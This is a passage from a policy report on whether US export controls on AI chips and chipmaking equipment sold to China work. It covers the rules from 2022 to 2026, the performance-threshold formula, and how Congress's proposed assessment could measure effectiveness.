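# Do US Chip Export Controls on China Work? The Evidence and How Congress Can Assess It

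## What the chip export controls restrict and what they were meant to achieve

An export control bars companies from sending an item abroad, or selling it to certain users or for certain uses, without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to China's purchases of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of the machines that make advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It has tightened them several times and, since the summer of 2025, has also loosened some of them. The government's aims for the controls have shifted over time too. Officials, chip companies and researchers disagree about whether the controls work, and a bill of April 2026, the Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act, would order the first official assessment.

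### Chips, memory and machines

An AI chip is a processor that carries out many simple calculations at once. Training and running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying numbers and adding up the results, which a modern AI chip does hundreds of trillions of times a second. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for video games. Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates the market, and AMD is its main American rival in GPUs. Neither owns a chip factory. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced designs, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

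A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers data faster by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right beside the processor, with thousands of connections between the two. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM.

Chipmaking equipment lays a thin film on a silicon wafer, prints a pattern on it with light, and etches away the unneeded material, repeating the cycle many times. The printing step, lithography, largely determines how small the circuits can be. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them. A factory without EUV machines can still make quite small circuits by exposing the same layer several times with DUV machines, a technique called multi-patterning, but this takes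 extra steps and produces more defective chips. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the other equipment.

Few firms supply any of this because entry is expensive and know-how builds up slowly. A leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars, so only a manufacturer with huge orders can pay for one, and each generation of machines depends on what engineers learned from the previous one. Software is a further barrier in AI chips, because developers have written years of code for Nvidia's products and are reluctant to rewrite it. This concentration gives the US government an opportunity, because it has to deal with only a handful of companies and allied governments, and the foreign companies mostly rely on American parts, software or machines.

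### How the restrictions reach a sale

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the Commerce Control List, which sets out controlled goods and the destinations for which each one needs a licence. When an exporter applies, BIS consults other departments and reviews the application under a policy it has announced in advance, which may be a presumption of approval, a case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the BIS rule that began the present system, set a presumption of denial for most applications to send AI chips to China. It set a case-by-case review for chipmaking equipment going to plants in China whose owners had their headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries. The review policy matters as much as the list, because BIS can open a market by changing the policy alone.

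Some controls depend on the item (technology controls), some on what the buyer will do with it (end-use controls) and some on who the buyer is (end-user controls). The main end-user control is the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to sell these organisations goods that an unlisted company in the same country might be able to buy without one.

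Companies on the Entity List can still receive some American technology, though people often talk about a listing as a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. BIS's guidance for SMIC restricted technology for chips below the 10-nanometre generation and required no licence for technology at 14 nanometres and above. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS reportedly licensed exports worth more than $100 billion to SMIC and the telecommunications company Huawei, which were both on the list. Companies can also escape a listing by reorganising. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government in November 2020 and reportedly moved some research teams to Honor. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers.

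The foreign direct product rule lets BIS control chips that US law would not normally reach, such as those a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese customer. If a factory abroad uses American technology, software or equipment to make a product that the rule covers, it needs a licence from BIS, much as an American exporter would. BIS applied the rule to Huawei in 2020, and Huawei lost its normal access to TSMC because practically every advanced foundry uses American machines. In October 2022 BIS added a version for advanced AI chips and another for items going to Chinese supercomputers. In December 2024 it extended the approach to chipmaking equipment and more kinds of chip, which brought South Korean memory makers under the controls. It exempted countries that had aligned their policies with American policy, and it had already negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands over equipment.

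BIS's 2022 rule also requires American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before they support the production of certain advanced chips in China, even if the goods involved contain nothing American.

### The sequence of rules

The Congressional Research Service's chronology is the basis for the entries below up to September 2025, and BIS's own notices for the later ones.

| Date | What BIS did |
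|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | Put Huawei and then SMIC on the Entity List; applied the foreign direct product rule to chips for Huawei |
| October 2022 | Required licences for powerful AI chips, supercomputer items and advanced chipmaking equipment going to China |
| October 2023 | Rewrote the chip limits to catch versions that Nvidia had designed for China; widened the controls to other countries and to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries |
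| December 2024 | Added HBM and more equipment; put 140 more organisations on the Entity List |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | Approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20, for which it had demanded a licence that spring |
| January 2026 | Moved chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review |
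| November 2026 | Required licences for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies; formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule |

The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious and shortest-lived of these, and BIS never enforced it. It sorted countries into three tiers. The rule would have let the United States and 18 partner countries trade AI chips without licences, capped the total computing power most other countries could import, and applied a presumption of denial to China, Russia and North Korea. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using third countries to get chips they could not buy at home.

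It is hard to say whether the controls tightened or loosened overall in 2025. BIS added 65 Chinese organisations to the Entity List in March and September, and it withdrew a standing authorisation under which Samsung and SK Hynix had supplied their Chinese plants. In the spring it told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to export to China. It lifted that requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms.

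As of early December 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lets exporters seek case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker AI chips, as long as the chips were already on sale in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. Shipments of the same chips to China from third countries still face a presumption of denial.

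*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the newest rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on November 19, 2026. It addresses a gap in the earlier rules, under which a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent time on one in another country. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt. BIS also extended the licence requirement for AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will be moved without a licence to a forbidden user or country. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the requirement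 in those five countries if they meet reporting requirements. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

BIS repealed only part of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the foreign direct product rule for advanced AI chips still applies to shipments to any country.

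### The formula, and the chips built to pass under it

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS needs a number that it can calculate for any design. Since 2023 the number has been total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 reflects that manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the larger of the two numbers being multiplied. In practice, one can multiply the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet, which already includes the factor of 2, by the bit length.

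Nvidia's data sheet for the A100, one of the chips BIS meant to stop in 2022, lists 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is 156 MacTOPS, so the TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. The A100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, at 624 trillion operations per second, so the TPP is the same. The formula includes bit length so that a maker cannot change the rating by quoting the speed for shorter or longer numbers. If the TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

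The 2022 limit was 4,800 on an almost identical measure, but a chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results, and slow links leave the chips idle. Nvidia made a version of the A100 for China, the A800, with the link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. It did the same to its newer H100 and sold the result as the H800. Nvidia could legally export both without a licence because their links were below the speed threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

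About a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded that the slower links made too little difference. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) said that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out, BIS dropped link speed, the parameter around which Nvidia had designed its China chips.

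BIS replaced it with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern transistors. A data-centre chip now falls into the most restricted class if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A lower class covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. BIS created a procedure for this lower class in which the exporter notifies the government, which then has 25 days to object.

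The A800 has the same TPP as the A100, 4,992, so it exceeded the old 4,800 threshold as soon as BIS dropped the link-speed criterion. It didn't take a density limit to capture the A800, although Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, reported that officials expected that limit to capture both the A800 and the H800. The density limit guards against a different workaround, buying many small chips in place of a few large ones. If Nvidia cut the A100 design, about 826 square millimetres, in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well under 4,800. Its density would stay at about 6.0, so it would still need a licence.

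Nvidia then designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit the new limits. Published specifications list its speed as 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 400 | Free | Licence needed |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | No longer relevant | Free (on sale only later) | Free |

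The H20's TPP is just below the 2,400 threshold. Dividing it by the chip's area of about 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of 2.9, just below the 3.2 threshold. These figures are unlikely to be a coincidence. The H20 also has a large amount of HBM, which TPP does not measure. That memory makes it well suited to running finished models, where fetching data often takes longer than the arithmetic. BIS restricted the H20 in the spring of 2025 by telling Nvidia to apply for an export licence.

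Chinese companies bought A800s, H800s and H20s lawfully, so a Chinese model trained on H800s is some evidence about the limits BIS set in 2022 but very little evidence of smuggling or weak enforcement.

BIS still uses TPP for its newer decisions. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the case-by-case policy of January 2026 covers chips with a TPP below 21,000. That limit is more than four times the level at which a chip needs a licence. The data-centre rule of November 2026 applies above a combined TPP of 12 million, whether in one data centre or several linked ones. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 based on Nvidia's published figures, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold.

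### What the government wanted

The stated purpose of the 2022 rule was "restricting the PRC's access to advanced computing for its military modernization" and for its intelligence work and surveillance. BIS gave military reasons first, writing that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning, run autonomous systems for radar and electronic warfare, and improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited China's surveillance of its citizens.

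The controls are much broader than that purpose. Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, technology moves between private companies and the armed forces, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that exporters could no longer tell a civilian order from a military one. It therefore restricted sales to everyone in the country. The link between advanced chips and weapons is also only partial. One commenter on the rule objected that Chinese military systems mostly use older chips that China makes itself. In its 2023 reply, BIS accepted that this may be true of certain weapons, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons do need advanced chips.

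The controls on equipment have a separate aim, which is to slow China's own chip industry. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that a Chinese ability to produce such advanced chips at home would itself be contrary to US interests. By 2023 the emphasis had moved towards AI. BIS wanted to keep China from getting the chips to train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, because it said such models could help with weapons design, cyberattacks and battlefield decisions. This aim requires limiting the total computing power available to all Chinese developers.

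Jake Sullivan, then National Security Advisor, set out the widest aim in a speech on September 16, 2022, three weeks before the first rule. He said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies, but should now keep "as large a lead as possible". BIS later described the October 2022 controls as consistent with that policy.

These aims overlap, but a control can advance one without advancing another. A weapons laboratory might need only a few hundred chips, which smugglers can supply, while a company training frontier models needs tens of thousands. The controls could therefore hold back Chinese AI companies but have very little effect on the military. The size of the US lead also depends on American progress, and the goal of a lead "as large as possible" does not specify how large a lead would count as success.

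The aims can also conflict. If Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they have a strong reason to buy Huawei's, and the money helps to build the industry that the equipment controls are supposed to slow. BIS conceded in 2023 that the restrictions "may give PRC indigenous providers an opportunity" to fill the gap, and said that it had tried to pick items that China needed and could not make. That defence weakens as Chinese firms learn to produce those items.

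From 2025 officials increasingly argued for selling chips to China to keep Chinese developers on American technology, so that they would not switch to domestic suppliers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 sales in July 2025 by saying that China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and that its developers would stay reliant on American products. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its license review for the H200, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in a BIS press release that the sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". President Trump, quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, cited jobs, manufacturing and the benefit to taxpayers. The government was to take 15% of the proceeds from the H20 and a 25% fee on the H200. These charges, along with the exchange of design software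 for rare earth magnets, suggest that the controls had also become a source of revenue and a bargaining tool, neither of which was among the purposes BIS gave in 2022.

Keeping China dependent on American chips conflicts directly with limiting its computing power, because every H200 that reaches a Chinese data centre increases both. Dependence is also hard to reconcile with the military aim, because if exporters cannot separate civilian from military buyers, some of the chips they sell will end up with the armed forces. It is fairly compatible with the equipment controls, since Chinese companies will depend on American chips for longer if Chinese factories cannot make good ones.

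One possible compromise is to sell China chips that are good enough to win customers from Huawei but too old to let Chinese developers catch up. Whether such a chip exists is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on Beijing. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese policy already aims at self-reliance and squeezes out foreign firms as domestic ones improve. In 2025, Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the H20 soon after Washington had approved it, and they effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. China may therefore buy American chips only for as long as it needs them.

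The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), reflects both lines of thinking. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) It says the United States will promote "the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commerce while denying uses that threaten US security. BIS will now review case by case whether an American exporter can ship H200 chips to a company in China, and whether a data centre in Malaysia can rent computing power to that company. In each case, reviewers must decide whether to accept the company as a customer or keep it short of computing power.

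## What an assessment has to measure

The *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (H.R. 8287), a US House bill, would require the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) to list every US control on chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China and analyse each one separately. Each analysis would cover the control's original goal, its effects on China and on American companies, and whether China can get comparable goods elsewhere. INR would also have to judge whether the control "has been and remains effective".

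The bill's opening section includes a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force, that the controls "have impacted" China's military modernisation, its chip industry and its development of advanced AI. This commits Congress to less than it seems, since a control that spurred China to build a stronger chip industry would also have had an impact. Still, it is awkward for the bill to state a finding on a question it orders an inquiry to answer. Representative Greg Stanton, the sponsor, filed the text again in June 2026 as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a proposed addition to the annual defence policy bill. He left out the statement of opinion but kept the list of measures word for word.

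### Four meanings of "effective"

People who say an export control works may mean that exporters obeyed it, that China got fewer chips or machines because of it, that the shortage slowed China down, or that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. These claims need different evidence, and any of them can be true while another is false.

*Program Evaluation* (2021), a glossary from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, defines four kinds of study. A process evaluation checks whether a programme is following its rules and design, and an outcome evaluation checks whether it has met its objectives. An impact evaluation estimates how much of the outcome the programme caused, and a cost-benefit analysis compares what it achieved with what it cost. An impact evaluation is needed to find out whether a control reduced supply and whether it slowed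 China, which are separate outcomes.

Nvidia obeyed the 2022 rule when it sold the A800 to China, yet BIS concluded a year later that the rule had made too little difference. Conversely, a control that smugglers regularly break may still cut supply, because smugglers charge more than ordinary distributors and deliver less. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), inefficient enforcement and a lack of resources are undermining the AI chip controls, but the size of the damage depends on how many chips get through. H.R. 8287 would require recommendations on enforcement and smuggling, but no estimate of how often people break each control. Without that estimate, INR could not tell whether a control failed because of its design or because nobody enforced it, two problems with quite different remedies.

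The Cold War illustrates the difference between cutting a rival's supply of technology and slowing its progress. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the effort to limit the flow of sensitive technology to the Soviet Union as largely successful. But a Hoover Institution paper cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) summarised historical studies that found no "substantial evidence" that the effort significantly affected Soviet technological development. Both could be right if the Soviet economy had problems that more Western technology would not have solved.

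Whether a control was worth its cost is partly a legal question. Under the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* on export controls, the government should use them only after fully considering the effect on the American economy. But the benefits are mostly to security, and there is no agreed way to convert them into dollars, the measure of most of the costs. H.R. 8287 would also require a list of controls that both failed to constrain China and did disproportionate harm to American industry. Read literally, this would leave out an effective control that costs too much and an ineffective one that costs companies little.

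### The bill's measures and possible indicators

H.R. 8287 specifies what to analyse but mostly leaves open how to measure it. The indicators below are ones that INR could plausibly use.

| What INR would analyse | Usable indicator | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Original goal | A quantity and date that fit the purpose in the published rule | Aims that officials kept private or adopted later |
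| Military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities | Controlled chips in Chinese procurement records | Secret purchases; how much the chips improve a weapon |
| Ability to develop, make and acquire advanced chips | Combined TPP of the AI chips China makes and imports in a year | Smuggled chips; production costs and defects |
| Chinese chip industry's revenue and market share | Sales by type of chip | Subsidies; sales that Chinese firms won because of the control |
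| AI capabilities | Computing power of the largest developers; lag behind the best US models | Idle chips; secret or overseas data centres |
| US companies' revenue and market share | Sales to China by product, against forecasts from before the control | Sales that Chinese rivals would have taken anyway |
| US long-term leadership | Research spending; technical lead in years | Damage that takes a decade to appear |
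| Verdict on effectiveness | Share of the goal that the control achieved, as a range | Whether other controls did the work |
| Foreign availability | Volume and performance of non-US substitutes that reach Chinese buyers | Substitutes that exist only because of the control |

The first problem is that BIS rarely attached numbers to its goals. GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025) similarly found that the responsible agencies had not linked their objectives to measurable outcomes with targets, so they could not fully assess their progress. If INR has to set targets for the chip controls years afterwards, it can make a control pass by choosing an easy target or fail by choosing an impossible one.

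The bill would judge a control by its stated security objective, but policy has changed since that objective was set. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that controls meant for a narrow set of technologies gradually spread to large parts of the chip and computing industries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the reopening of H200 sales and Congress's growing interest in restricting remote access as mixed signals about the American goal. A control could therefore fail by the 2022 standard but succeed by the 2026 one, so INR would do well to report on both.

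Even small numbers of chips matter when assessing military effects. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* describes Chinese military and affiliated institutions buying H100s in small batches as late as January 2023. Such purchases prove that some chips get past the controls, but they provide little evidence of how the buyers used them. A lack of purchase records may only mean that buyers have become more careful.

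Even counting chips is difficult, because China gets them from several sources and reports count them in different units. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites testimony by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. China had reportedly imported about 1 million downgraded Nvidia chips legally the year before, and a shell company had illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC for Huawei. Counting only domestic output would therefore miss most of the supply. CSIS describes the 2 million TSMC chips as chiplets, two of which go into each Huawei Ascend 910C processor, so they would make about 1 million of those processors. Adding up TPP avoids some of this confusion, though it ignores memory.

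A rise in China's market share can also have more than one explanation. According to a report that CSIS quotes, China's share of the world memory chip market rose from virtually zero to 5% in five years of tightening restrictions, led by ChangXin Memory Technologies. The equipment controls may have failed, or Chinese customers may have turned to a domestic supplier because they feared losing access to foreign ones. Sales of ordinary memory are also weak evidence of an ability to make HBM. CSIS adds that American and allied companies reportedly know less about the Chinese industry now that they do less business there, so the controls may have reduced the evidence about their own effects.

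National totals of AI chips are the easiest figures to find, but they can mislead. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. He warned against "legibility theater", meaning measuring what is easy to count instead of what matters. China could give a large part of its chips to one developer, and he thought it could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, at about 100,000 chips. Totals can also overstate China's capacity if many of its chips are idle. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused. INR would need figures for individual developers, and for chips in use as well as chips delivered.

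American losses are easier to find in company accounts, but the accounts do not show what caused them. When the government demanded licences for the H20 in 2025, Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar inventory charge, which *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) cites as a sign of the disruption. The charge covers stock the company could not use as planned, so it is a poor guide to sales lost over several years. H.R. 8287 sensibly requires INR to find out whether lost revenue went to allied or Chinese companies. A sale that moves from Applied Materials to Tokyo Electron hurts an American company but does not help fund a Chinese competitor.

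On long-term leadership, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that a 2024 CSIS study found no harm to innovation across thirty firms. That is reassuring about the first two years of the controls, but cuts to research budgets today may not affect products until much later.

### Foreign availability as a test

If China can buy an equally good product from someone else, the American seller loses a sale and the US control has little effect on China. The U.S. Code therefore describes multilateral controls as the most effective, and unilateral controls on items widely available abroad as generally less effective. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), Congress went further in a 1988 amendment to the export control law of the time, which barred unilateral national security controls on items with foreign availability.

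The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* still contains a formal test for whether foreign supply undermines a control. The item must in fact be available to the country from a non-US source, be of comparable quality, and be available in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. Quality includes performance, technological approach, ease of maintenance and service life. If an item passes, the Secretary of Commerce lifts the national security control or approves the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse or the President overrides the finding. A President who overrides the finding must negotiate with the supplying countries' governments to end the foreign supply. The test dates from 1996, and its list of controlled countries includes China but also still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

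For such countries, the regulation defines "sufficient quantity" as enough to meet military needs. That definition does not suit controls meant to limit a whole country's AI computing power. Huawei's 200,000 chips in 2025 might well cover what the Chinese armed forces need, but that is far fewer than the roughly one million Nvidia chips that Chinese buyers imported in 2024. If Huawei's chips counted as comparable, they could meet the test for foreign availability while AI developers were still badly short of chips. INR would have to set a separate quantity for each aim.

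H.R. 8287 would also require INR to say whether the substitute comes from China or from an ally. Washington can try to persuade the Netherlands or Japan to restrict a machine, but it has no such option with a Chinese supplier. Smuggled Nvidia chips do not belong in this test, since better enforcement could stop them.

The timing of a Chinese substitute also matters. If it existed before the control, that suggests the control was pointless from the start. A substitute that appeared three years later may have taken all that time and a lot of money to develop, and may have been developed because of the control.

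### What would have happened without the control

Every estimate of a control's effect on China depends on a counterfactual, a judgement of what would have happened without the control. GAO tried to construct a counterfactual for Russia and estimated that the country's economic growth in 2022 was about 6 percentage points lower than it might have been without that year's events. It found no statistically significant difference for 2023 and 2024.

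GAO used a method called synthetic control. Economists find a weighted mix of other countries that together resembled Russia before 2022, and treat the mix's later growth as the growth Russia would have had without the invasion and sanctions. *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* estimates the combined effect of the two because both came in the same year. A suitable mix is hard to find for Chinese chips. No other country has both a heavily subsidised chip industry and an AI sector on that scale, and the nearest candidates, South Korea and Taiwan, have gained and lost business because of the same controls.

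Four other developments could easily pass for effects of the controls, or hide them.

**Self-reliance.** China set up its main state investment fund for chips, known as the Big Fund, in September 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rule. Some of the growth in Chinese chipmaking since then would have happened anyway. But CSIS describes Beijing spending more in response to the controls. To estimate how much the controls added, INR would have to compare actual spending with China's earlier plans and trends.

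**Stockpiling.** Chinese chipmakers rushed to buy Dutch and Japanese equipment before those countries' controls took full effect. Suppose a company needs 100 machines a year, and buys 180 in the year before a control and 20 in the year after. Its imports have fallen by 89%, but it has all 200 machines it needed for the two years, so the control has not yet reduced its production. A study of only those two years would wrongly find a large effect, and might end just before the real effect began.

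**Better algorithms.** Developers everywhere keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Chinese models can therefore improve even while a control limits China's supply of chips, and they might have improved more with additional chips. Some of the efficiency may also be a response to the shortage. A Brookings essay from January 2025, also cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. If so, that part of the improvement should count against the controls.

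**World demand.** Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American chip company's revenue rises from $100 billion to $180 billion after a control but would have reached $200 billion without it. The control cost the company $20 billion, even though its revenue nearly doubled. If its factories are fully booked, however, it can sell other customers most of the chips China would have bought. A worldwide shortage would also have limited China's purchases without any control.

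The AI Frontiers commentary gives the most explicit counterfactual for Chinese chipmaking. In its scenario, without American pressure on the Netherlands, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more. The Chinese government would likely have invested more, and SMIC could have become the largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. The claim about the first machine is well founded, because there was a specific sale to block. The later claims depend on how quickly SMIC would have learned to use the machines and how much money Beijing would have provided. Dates also matter, because the October 2022 rule should get no credit for blocking a sale that the Dutch had stopped three years earlier.

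INR could look for a comparison inside China instead. The commentary cites older types of chip, for which China could buy machines freely and expanded enough to drive down Western firms' profits. Without the controls, advanced chips might have followed the same path. But some of that expansion happened because the controls kept Chinese manufacturers out of advanced chips, so the comparison probably overstates what the controls prevented.

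Sanctions raise the same problems. GAO's *Economic Sanctions* lists shifting goals, a lack of reliable data and the difficulty of isolating effects among the obstacles to measuring how well sanctions work. In 2019, officials from State, Treasury and Commerce told GAO that their agencies had not assessed on their own whether sanctions met broader policy goals.

### Controls that depend on one another

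H.R. 8287 would require a verdict on each control, but an AI chip needs both a processor and high-bandwidth memory. A country can finish only as many chips as the scarcer of the two allows:

**output = the smaller of processor supply and memory supply**

Suppose one control restricts the equipment China needs to make processors and another restricts its purchases of memory. The numbers in this table are invented and are in chips per year.

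| Controls in force | Enough processors for | Enough memory for | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and memory | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Memory only | 2,000,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Equipment only | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Neither | 2,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 |

Lifting the equipment control alone adds no chips, because memory is the bottleneck. An assessor who looked at that control in isolation would conclude that it had failed. Lifting the memory control alone adds 600,000 chips a year, and lifting both adds 1,100,000. The equipment control therefore holds back 500,000 chips a year if the memory control is lifted.

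The problem is worse if both supplies are equally tight. If China had enough processors and memory for exactly 400,000 chips, lifting only one control would not increase output. INR might then list both controls as failures, and if the government repealed them together, output would nearly quadruple.

Real controls are linked in this way. According to AI Frontiers, most of the HBM used with Huawei's processors in mid-2025 came from abroad, through purchases or smuggling. Controls can also substitute for one another. If China could import all the Nvidia chips it wanted, restricting its chipmaking equipment would do little to limit its computing power in the short run.

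INR could sort the controls into a few packages, such as finished chips, memory, equipment and overseas computing, because ten controls can be on or off in 1,024 combinations, too many to test. For each package, it could estimate the effect of lifting it alone and of lifting it along with the others. It would have to repeat these estimates from time to time because the bottleneck changes. If a Chinese company learned to make good HBM, the memory control would lose its effect and the equipment control might suddenly matter.

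### Turning a shortage into a delay

"Eight times fewer chips" is hard to judge by itself, and it helps to convert a shortage into time. Suppose that a control leaves China with 1/k of the computing power it would otherwise have, and that without the control this computing power would double every d months. China is then where it would have been some months earlier:

**delay = d × log₂(k)**

The logarithm is the number of doublings it takes to multiply something by k. To use invented numbers, an eightfold shortage is three doublings (2 × 2 × 2). If each doubling takes ten months, the delay is 30 months.

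The estimated delay is not very sensitive to errors in k. A sixfold shortage gives about 26 months and a tenfold one about 33. But the delay is directly proportional to the doubling time, so if computing power doubles every five months, the same eightfold shortage means a delay of only 15 months. INR would need a good estimate of the growth rate as much as a good count of chips.

k should measure only the shortage the controls caused, but a common mistake is to use the whole gap between China and the United States. If China has an eighth of America's computing power and would have had a quarter without the controls, the controls caused a twofold shortage. If computing power doubles every ten months, China is 30 months behind, and the controls account for ten of those months. The other 20 come from everything else that put the United States ahead.

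The formula also assumes steady growth, with the shortage staying at k. The 30 months measure how far back China is on the path it would have followed, not how long it will take to recover. If China's actual supply doubles only every 20 months, it will need 60 months to grow eightfold, and by then the uncontrolled level would be higher still. Under a fixed performance limit, the delay grows by a month every month if the best chips keep improving and buyers cannot compensate by buying more chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes impressive growth in both the computing and the memory performance of Nvidia's chips.

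A delay in computing power may not mean an equal delay in what people can do with it. If the shortage leads Chinese developers to halve the computing power they need for a given model, an eightfold shortage has the effect of a fourfold one, and the delay shrinks from 30 months to 20. If Beijing concentrates its chips in one company, that company may avoid a delay while the rest of the country faces a long one.

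The value of a delay depends on when it occurs. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* argues that the value of the controls depends largely on whether AI transforms the economy within two or three years or takes a decade or more. In the first case, a 30-month delay could cover most of the critical period, while in the second, China would have time to build much of its own supply. Harithas, in CSIS's analysis, expects the controls to have more effect later. He thought China could piece together competitive clusters for now from smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips, but that this would stop working if training a leading model took millions of chips by 2030. If he is right, a control could look like a failure in INR's report and still succeed a few years later, though that would be too late if the next two or three years are decisive.

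## Government records and audits

In January 2024, Senators Mitt Romney and Maggie Hassan asked GAO to find out whether the chip controls were working. GAO's report that December described in detail how BIS wrote and ran the rules, but it did not judge whether they had achieved their aims. Other official reviews since 2024 have covered BIS's staffing, licensing, inspections abroad and penalties. Together, these reviews contain a good deal of evidence about how well the government runs the controls but very little about what has happened in China.

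### The senators' request and GAO's answer

In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Romney (2024), the senators asked GAO to study how effective the October 2022 rule, as amended a year later, had been at preventing China from acquiring advanced chips or learning to make them. The senators reasoned that effectiveness would depend on companies' compliance, American enforcement and allied support, so GAO could have answered all five of their questions without learning how many chips China had. A control can meet all three of these conditions for success and still fail to slow China down.

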